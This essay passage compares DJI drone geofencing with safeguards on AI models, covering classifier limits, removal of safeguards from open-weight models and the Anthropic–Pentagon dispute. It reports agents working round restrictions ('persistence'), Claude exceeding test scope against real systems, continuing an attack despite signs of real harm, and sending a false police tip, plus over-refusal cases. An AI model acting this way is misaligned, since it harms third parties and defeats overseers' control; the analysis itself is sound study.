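DJI is one company with one main product, and it held about 70% of its American market, so its history cannot show what will happen to an AI provider with several strong rivals. Three of the five lessons also depend on the same sequence of events. DJI drew some zones wider than the law did, so authorised pilots needed exemptions, and slow exemptions gave some of them a reason to buy a modification. If that sequence was peculiar to DJI, all three lessons are in doubt.

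The lessons on over-refusal, exemptions and evasion are also supported by evidence that doesn't depend on DJI's experience. Anthropic and OpenAI both concede that they block some legitimate security work, and their verification schemes suggest that some users need exemptions. The audit of unofficial services and the British warning support the lesson on evasion. The last lesson needs the least evidence, because any company can withdraw a limit that no law or contract obliges it to keep.

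The first lesson relies most heavily on the drone evidence, and the Tampa study is weak evidence for it. The experiments on AI warnings tested something else, and the dark-web study compared one warning with another. A company that decided whether to replace its blocks with warnings based on DJI's example would largely be guessing how its own users behave.

The AI evidence is also narrow. Most of it concerns two American companies and one field, and it consists of cases that fit the lessons. A fairer test would also look for limits that caused few complaints and created no market for ways around them. Anthropic's matching of uploaded images against known child sexual abuse material may be one. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to upload such an image to a chatbot, so the limit obstructs few authorised users.

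## Where does the comparison with drones fail?

A DJI drone shares some features with a hosted AI model and others with an open-weight one.

| | DJI drone | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the check run? | On the drone | On the provider's servers | On the user's machine |
| Who holds the machine? | The owner | The provider | The user, or a company the user rents from |
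| Can the maker update it? | Yes, though often only if the owner installs the update | Yes, for everyone at once | No, it can only publish a new version |
| Can the maker see its use? | In part, through accounts and unlock requests | Yes | No |
| Can the maker recall a copy? | No, though a drone could stop working without a mandatory update | Users never have a copy, and the provider can withdraw the model | No |

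Like an open-weight model, the drone had its check built in and was in its owner's possession, so the owner could tamper with the check in private. But DJI could still act after the sale, like the provider of a hosted model. It could change the zones, fix weaknesses in the firmware and make some updates mandatory. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of an open-weight model gives up such options for good.

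Some people use an open-weight model through a hosting company, which can add its own classifier and keep its own records. The original developer has no say in this, and a user who dislikes one company's rules can run the same model somewhere else.

### Place and purpose

A satellite receiver can locate a drone to within a few metres, and anyone with the map can check afterwards whether it was inside a zone. If DJI blocked a place that the law left open, a better map could fix the mistake. A chatbot's provider, however, has to infer from text what someone intends to do with an answer, because no instrument can measure intent. People with opposite aims can send the same text.

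This puts a ceiling on how accurate a classifier can be. Imagine that 1,000 people ask exactly the same question about a weakness in a web server, and that 990 of them want to repair it while 10 want to exploit it. A classifier that reads only the question has to treat them all alike, so it either refuses 990 legitimate users or lets 10 attackers through. More generally, if a share *p* of the people who send a given text mean harm, the share that the classifier gets wrong is at least

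min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

In the example, that is 1%, and the classifier can reach it only by answering everyone, including attackers. A more powerful classifier can't do better with the same text.

A provider can do better by learning more from the rest of the conversation, the account's history or proof of the user's job. Verified access works this way. But a professional certificate only shows what someone does for a living, so the provider still has to trust them not to misuse the answer.

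Good and bad uses overlap a lot in cybersecurity. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A limit strict enough to stop the attackers might also have stopped the defenders.

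The same ambiguity makes safeguards hard to compare. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. That could mean that GLM-5.2 has weaker protection, or that it refuses fewer students and doctors. The researchers who tracked drones in Florida had a milder version of this problem. They knew where each drone was but not whether its pilot had permission, though an agency can look that up.

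A limit based on the purpose of use can also affect people it was not aimed at. Anthropic's covert limit on Claude Fable 5 was meant to hinder companies building competing models, but independent researchers do much of the same work. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that these researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" before it backed down.

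The user's purpose matters less for a few subjects. Almost nobody has an innocent reason to ask for working instructions for a nerve agent, so a provider can block that subject without judging the person, much as DJI blocked flights over a runway. It is still hard to decide which questions belong to such a subject, as Anthropic found when Fable 5's biology classifier caught questions about blood tests.

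### One aircraft, many copies

Removing the limits from a DJI drone unlocked only that drone. Even after free modifications appeared in 2017, each new user had to buy a drone, which could crash or be seized by police. The Russian group behind the 1001 firmware relied on more than 400 service centres to modify drones one at a time.

Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model can publish the result, and anyone who downloads it gets a model without them. If the work cost a hypothetical $10,000 and 10,000 people downloaded the model, that would be $1 per person. They would still have to own or rent computers that could run it, but none of them would have to repeat the work.

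The danger therefore depends on how hard the safeguards are to remove. AISI reports that anyone with a model's parameters can often easily reverse its trained refusals, the usual safeguard. It also reports that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of two recent open-weight models.

Published safety results can also make safeguards look more durable than they are. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for altered models, notes that researchers often evaluate only the original model, and that customisation for harmless purposes can weaken safeguards. A company that adapts a model to its own paperwork may therefore weaken them by accident.

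The most encouraging result comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered text about biological threats out of the data used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. This is more like building a drone too weak to reach an airliner's height than adding a geofence, because the model lacks the dangerous knowledge that a safeguard would otherwise have to protect. The filtered models withstood deliberate attempts to train the knowledge back in for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly as much text as 2,000 novels. The researchers found no comparable earlier study that had tested its safeguards so heavily. Harmless further training did not bring the knowledge back either, and combining the filter with other safeguards strengthened the protection.

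Leaving material out of a model's training data may not work equally well for every subject. A developer can leave out specialised biology and still have a useful general model. Leaving out everything that helps an attacker break into computers would be harder, because much of it is ordinary programming knowledge.

Methods that try to protect a model after pretraining have worked less well. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which calls these methods promising but so far hard to make robust. Techniques meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge have tended to hide it instead of removing it. The framework also describes newer approaches, but nobody has yet demonstrated them on models as large as the leading ones.

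DJI could tolerate some failures because it could patch its firmware after people found a weakness. The developer of an open-weight model can't patch or delete copies that other people have downloaded, even if it removes the model from its own website. The safeguards in each release therefore have to withstand every method that anyone invents later.

That permanence is also one reason people want open-weight models. AISI says their benefits include letting users keep their data private and build on a model that its developer can't change or withdraw. DJI's compulsory activation in 2017 showed how unwelcome such changes can be. A developer that kept the power to recall every copy couldn't offer that permanence.

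### Finding the person afterwards

After DJI removed its blocks, American authorities could still look for the pilot of an illegal flight, with some help from Remote ID. The same approach can work for AI misuse if someone notices the harm and a record connects it to a person within the law's reach.

Providers of hosted models have good records. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company describes looking for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August it discovered that it had missed some transcripts, and these contained a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. An initial scan for signs of internet access passed on 9.2 million, or

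9.2 million ÷ 481 million ≈ 1.9%

Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four cases and no others as serious. The transcripts came from Anthropic's own work, and a provider has less freedom to search its customers' conversations. But the search shows that a provider can look again months later, even if it missed something the first time.

Without the provider's records, a victim may not know that an AI was involved. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it on 7 October because Anthropic told them. If an open-weight model on a private computer had sent the same tip, there would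 have been no provider to tell them.

Investigators don't always need such records, because many crimes leave other evidence. A fraudster who writes messages with an open-weight model still has to collect the money, and the payment may lead to an arrest. Physical evidence led investigators to Peter Akemann, whose drone hit the firefighting plane over Los Angeles. A hosted model's records, on the other hand, may lead only to a reseller of access or a stolen account.

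Even a traceable offender may do more harm than any punishment can answer for. For a penalty to make an offender bear the full expected cost of the harm, it has to be

penalty = harm ÷ chance of being caught

Akemann had to pay $147,000 in restitution. If the authorities caught one such pilot in ten, the penalty would need to be $1.47 million, which few people could pay. For an attack that killed thousands, no fine or prison sentence would be severe enough, and some attackers would not expect to live to be punished.

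For harm on that scale, prevention has to be the main safeguard. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added safeguards aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It said these should cause refusals only on "a very narrow set of topics", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You*. A provider could reasonably block requests that might contribute to mass killing and rely more on records and account bans for fraud or harassment. This works only for hosted models, because the developer of an open-weight model can't keep records of its use or ban anyone. Even minor misuse of those models is left to the police.

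### Agents that work round restrictions

When a DJI drone reached the edge of a Restricted Zone, it hovered, and only a person could try to get around the restriction. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, and it chooses many of those steps itself. If a restriction blocks the task, the agent itself may try to get around it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude also reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round limits on its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in Fortune. The company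 said the cases had minimal real-world effect and that it was changing Claude's training to make them less likely.

Of these examples, the fetching tool is the most like a drone getting past its own geofence, because the limit was on the agent itself. Most of the others involved barriers on other people's systems. In none of them did Claude help a customer get past Anthropic's safety classifiers, so they aren't evidence that agents undermine the usage limits meant for people.

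Persistence can defeat a restriction that would stop a single attempt. Suppose that each new approach has a 1% chance of success and that an agent tries 100 independent approaches. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A drone that reaches the same restricted zone 100 times runs the same check and gets the same answer each time. An AI agent may keep trying after it is blocked. Users value this persistence when the agent is fixing a program or looking for a document, so a developer can't simply train it away.

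More serious cases have come from security tests in which someone had told the model to attack a target. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its transcripts, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

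These tests ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so the 21% figure does not apply to ordinary use. Anthropic said that in the four earlier cases the models never strayed from the exercise, did not hide what they had done and sometimes tried to stop. It thought such behaviour was unlikely unless someone had asked Claude to carry out an attack.

In a less reassuring follow-up experiment, Anthropic altered a transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger hints that its surroundings were real. The model recognised that real harm had become more likely, but it attacked anyway. An agent, like a drone pilot, may understand a warning and carry on, which is a good reason to put the barrier outside the model. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, a restriction that does not depend on the model's judgement.

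DJI only had to design its limits around what a drone's owner might do. A company that deploys agents also has to consider what the agent will try, even when the customer is honest and has asked for nothing forbidden.

### Switching to an open-weight model

Hosted AI models avoid the drone's main weakness, tampering, because the provider holds the machine. Nobody can sell a Coptersafe kit for it, and the provider can fix a weakness for every user in an afternoon. But someone who can't get past a hosted model's limits can use a different model, and the best open-weight models are not far behind the best hosted ones.

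Several groups have tried to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI publishes regular estimates, listed in its *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests.

| Estimate | What it covers | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
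| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The private benchmarks probably give the fairer comparison of general ability, because developers can't have trained a model on questions they have never seen. The estimates differ on the trend. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025, while *How far behind are open models?* found that the overall gap had been growing since January 2025. All the estimates put the gap at less than a year.

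A few months can still make a large difference in ability. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out in June 2026, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest American hosted models. In April, two hosted models had shown some of the largest jumps in AISI's testing history. AISI said its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match them.

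But an open-weight model is already good enough for many purposes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Open-weight models can also do some harmful tasks. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

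Switching to an open-weight model can even save money. AISI tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model released less than seven months earlier. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, did not get as far, but its run cost only $1.19.

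AI resembles drones on this point. A pilot who was tired of DJI's blocks could buy another company's drone or build one, and official oversight does not prevent AI users from making a similar switch. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of new models so far does not cover open ones.

A limit on a hosted model can still delay the spread of a dangerous ability. If open-weight models trail hosted ones by six months, an ability that first appears in a hosted model in January will be available without the same safeguards around July. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the hosted models first. How much that time helps depends on how quickly they can act. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities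 openly, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because hospitals can't adapt within a week as ransomware gangs can.

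## Who should decide what the software forbids?

For more than a decade, DJI decided where its drones could fly, and then it left the decision to pilots. At least four parties could make that decision: the device's owner, its manufacturer, its operator, and the state. The owner and the operator are often the same person, but the arguments for them differ. The argument for the owner is that people have a right to control the software on something they have bought. The argument for the operator is that software should not block anyone, because the law can punish people who misuse a device.

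### The owner

The ownership argument became prominent in early 2015, when DJI announced its compulsory Washington update for drones that people had already bought. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, wrote that the update reinforced the idea that drone owners "don't really own anything at all". DJI could add or remove features without their agreement or even their knowledge.

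EFF (2015) was more worried about the power to change a product than about flights over Washington. Some lenders had installed devices that could stop a car from starting, and one woman could not take her daughter to hospital because she was three days late with a payment. Someone other than the maker might use that power too. The FBI had once tried to listen to drivers through OnStar, a dashboard communication system, and failed only because this would have interfered with emergency calls. EFF wanted owners to be free to install firmware they could inspect and trust, and blamed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for discouraging them.

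The main reply is that other people bear much of the risk. Buying a drone had never given anyone the right to fly it over Washington, and EFF itself conceded that there were reasons to restrict the airspace there. Techdirt's *You Don't Own What You Bought* complained that people living inside DJI's new zone could no longer fly in their local park, but a reader answered that most other aircraft were already banned in that area.

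That reply justifies banning the flight, but not necessarily banning changes to the software. An owner who modifies a drone and flies it only where the law allows endangers nobody, unless the change makes the drone less stable. The ownership argument is therefore a strong objection to punishing modification in itself, but a weak one to airspace rules. For AI, it applies most naturally to someone running an open-weight model on their own computer. A customer of a hosted model has bought a service, so the argument gives them little claim to change its limits.

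### The maker

Software limits let a manufacturer reach people who have never heard of the rules. The security expert Bruce Schneier started a debate about such limits on his blog in February 2015 with *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*. He described DJI's zones as a form of digital rights management (DRM), the software that film and music companies use to control what buyers do with their copies, and predicted that the zones would "fail in all the ways that DRM fails". Technology Liberation Front's *DRM for Drones Will Fail* (2015) had made the same comparison two weeks earlier and called the restrictions "complete overkill".

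Several of Schneier's readers thought he had misunderstood the purpose of the zones. One said they would keep users from unknowingly breaking the law. Another said they would keep honest people honest and remove the excuse that a violation was accidental. After DJI dropped its American blocks, TechRadar's *DJI is trusting users to fly their drones safely* made a similar case for keeping them, arguing that nobody could trust every drone owner to follow basic safety rules.

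Schneier was right that people would get round the limits, since modifications were on sale by 2017. But his readers had the better argument about the consequences. A single unprotected copy of a film can supply everyone who wants one, so DRM has to stop nearly all copying to be of much use. A geofence aimed at careless pilots can be useful without being that reliable.

A better objection is that a maker has no public mandate. A reader called Allen asked Schneier who would maintain the database of zones and who would check requests to change it. DJI did both, and its map errors and slow unlocks show that Allen's concern was justified. DJI's spokesman Michael Perry pointed out that anyone determined to avoid geofencing could "buy another quad-copter". Competition does restrain a maker, but it helps little when a customer has already paid for the drone or when one company sells most of the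 drones on the market.

### The operator, under ordinary law

Allen also asked whether cars should be unable to break the speed limit. Most people accept that a driver can speed and may be fined for it, and another reader summed up the principle as "Rules, not tools". DJI took much the same position when it removed its blocks. The advantage is that a police officer or judge can take account of circumstances, such as a driver rushing someone to hospital. A car that could not exceed the limit would hold that driver to it despite the emergency.

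One reader replied that drivers have passed a test, while anyone could fly a drone. Another said that a reckless driver risks his own life, but a drone pilot stands safely on the ground. Both differences weaken the comparison with cars, though the first is smaller now that the United States has a safety test for hobbyists.

Two readers suggested a compromise. One said he would be happy with a default that kept his drone away from airports, provided he could see the list of zones and change it. The other predicted that free warnings, or stops that pilots could bypass, would spread to every drone as a useful feature, while a compulsory block would annoy people until they removed it. DJI's current warnings are close to this compromise. A default that pilots can switch off suits those who know the rules and helps those who don't, but it does little to stop people who knowingly ignore them.

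### The state

A government, unlike a company, can apply the same limit to every maker. It can also hold a public debate first, and people can vote out the politicians responsible or challenge the rule in court. These are strong reasons to prefer a mandate when a product could do serious harm, because without one the public is only as protected as the most careless company's limit allows.

A mandate might be rigid and hard to reverse. Blackman (2015), in *Geofencing Drones for Security*, reported a prediction that lawmakers would seize on DJI's update as an easy fix and require geofencing across the industry, and that circumventing drone firmware for any reason would then become illegal. The American Civil Liberties Union thought rules built into consumer goods would sometimes be a good thing but at other times might "drown us in petty bureaucratic constraints".

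The United States never mandated geofencing for drones, and a legislature may also fail to act on AI. In March 2026 EFF argued that Congress and the courts should restrict government surveillance, and that Americans' privacy should not depend on contract negotiations between technology companies and the government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said much the same in an interview: "I actually do believe it is Congress's job." But a bill to stop the government from buying personal data that it would otherwise need legal authority to collect had passed the House in 2024 and failed in the Senate. Until Congress acts, companies may have to decide for themselves what their software forbids.

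A state can use its power to remove limits as well as impose them. Senator Schumer wanted to force drone makers to block flights, while the Pentagon later pressed Anthropic to stop restricting what the military could do with Claude.

### US security concerns about DJI

A maker that can update a drone to keep it away from an airport could also update it to collect different data or to stop flying. Customers worry more about this when a foreign government might influence the maker. Senator Feinstein praised DJI in 2015 for using its power to update customers' drones, but in January 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese law could compel companies to hand over data, and that firmware updates controlled by Chinese companies could introduce data collection without the user's knowledge.

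The Pentagon put DJI on its list of Chinese military companies in 2022. DJI denied that the Chinese military owned or controlled it, but a federal judge upheld the listing in September 2025. DJI also faced a deadline under a defence law passed in December 2024, which gave US security agencies a year to decide whether its equipment posed an unacceptable risk. If none of them decided in time, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have to add DJI to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security threat and will not approve. DJI repeatedly asked the agencies to begin the review.

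On 22 December 2025, just before the deadline, the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list, including those of DJI's foreign rivals. It acted on a finding by national security officials that such drones could be used for surveillance, data theft or attacks. New models could no longer get the approval they needed for sale in the United States. Shops could still sell models that the FCC had already approved, and owners could keep flying their drones.

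The officials published no technical audit of DJI's software, so their decision did not settle whether it was safe. They were concerned with what a foreign-made drone could do, and DJI could not rule that out by pointing to its past behaviour. DJI had removed its geofence blocks in the United States eleven months earlier, but this did not help because the company could still send out updates.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

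An American company can cause a similar worry. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which an AI system could select and attack targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

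The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Judge Rita Lin later noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

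Anthropic refused on 26 February, in a statement accepting that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The formal letter was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

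The two disputed limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government version had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

Claude's trained refusals were different because they came with the model. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found that restrictions of this kind had stopped tasks for government users more than once. Lin's order describes one such case from 2025, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

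Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, raised another concern. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. If he was right, the arrangement would have resembled a DJI unlock, but with far more at stake if the company didn't answer quickly. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

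### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk under the law | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Anthropic's power over Claude | It cannot reach a deployed model | It shapes each new version through training |
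| Why the government acted | To punish criticism, in breach of the First Amendment | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The appeals court's majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". When Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch, Katsas answered that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic would decide how to train them. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

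Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion and deception, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the company's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or be labelled a national security threat.

As a practical matter, the majority is right that a commander who can't inspect how a supplier trains a model has reason to care what that supplier wants the model to refuse. But this is true of every AI company. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Anthropic's openness also gave the Pentagon a chance to choose another supplier before it relied on Claude for a forbidden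 task. Lin accepted that the department was free to do so, but objected to the penalties it added.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The technology trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) to the uncertainty for other contractors.

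The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few to base a forecast on.

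### Who decides when the customer is the government

The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" would let the operator decide within the limits of ordinary law, much as DJI says that pilots are responsible for following the rules. This has some appeal for an army, because voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. But a government, unlike a drone pilot, has considerable freedom to interpret the laws that bind it. EFF (2026) pointed to a long history of illegal surveillance that officials had justified with questionable readings of the law. Secrecy makes such readings harder to correct, because people who do not know that an agency is watching them cannot easily take it to court.

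EFF defended Anthropic's right to keep its limits, arguing that forcing a company to rewrite its code to remove them would be compelled speech. This is consistent with its criticism of DJI in 2015, because DJI had changed a product that people already owned, while Anthropic was refusing to supply a product on the customer's terms. But Anthropic's position has the same weakness as DJI's map, because a private company was deciding which lawful uses to forbid. Anthropic was well placed to make the technical claim that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Its view of surveillance, however, was mainly a judgement about politics and law, where a company has no special authority.

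In both disputes, officials treated a maker's influence over its software as a danger in itself. Neither the FCC's decision on drones nor the Pentagon's on Claude rested on a published case of the maker sabotaging a customer. But officials feared that DJI might secretly interfere on behalf of a foreign government, whereas the dispute with Anthropic began with two restrictions that the American company had written into its contract.

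Another difference is that DJI could change drones its customers already had, while Anthropic could not change a model in the Pentagon's hands. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it, and Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why those tests were insufficient. The tests could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, but the Pentagon would learn more from them about how Claude behaves than from judging whether Anthropic was hostile.
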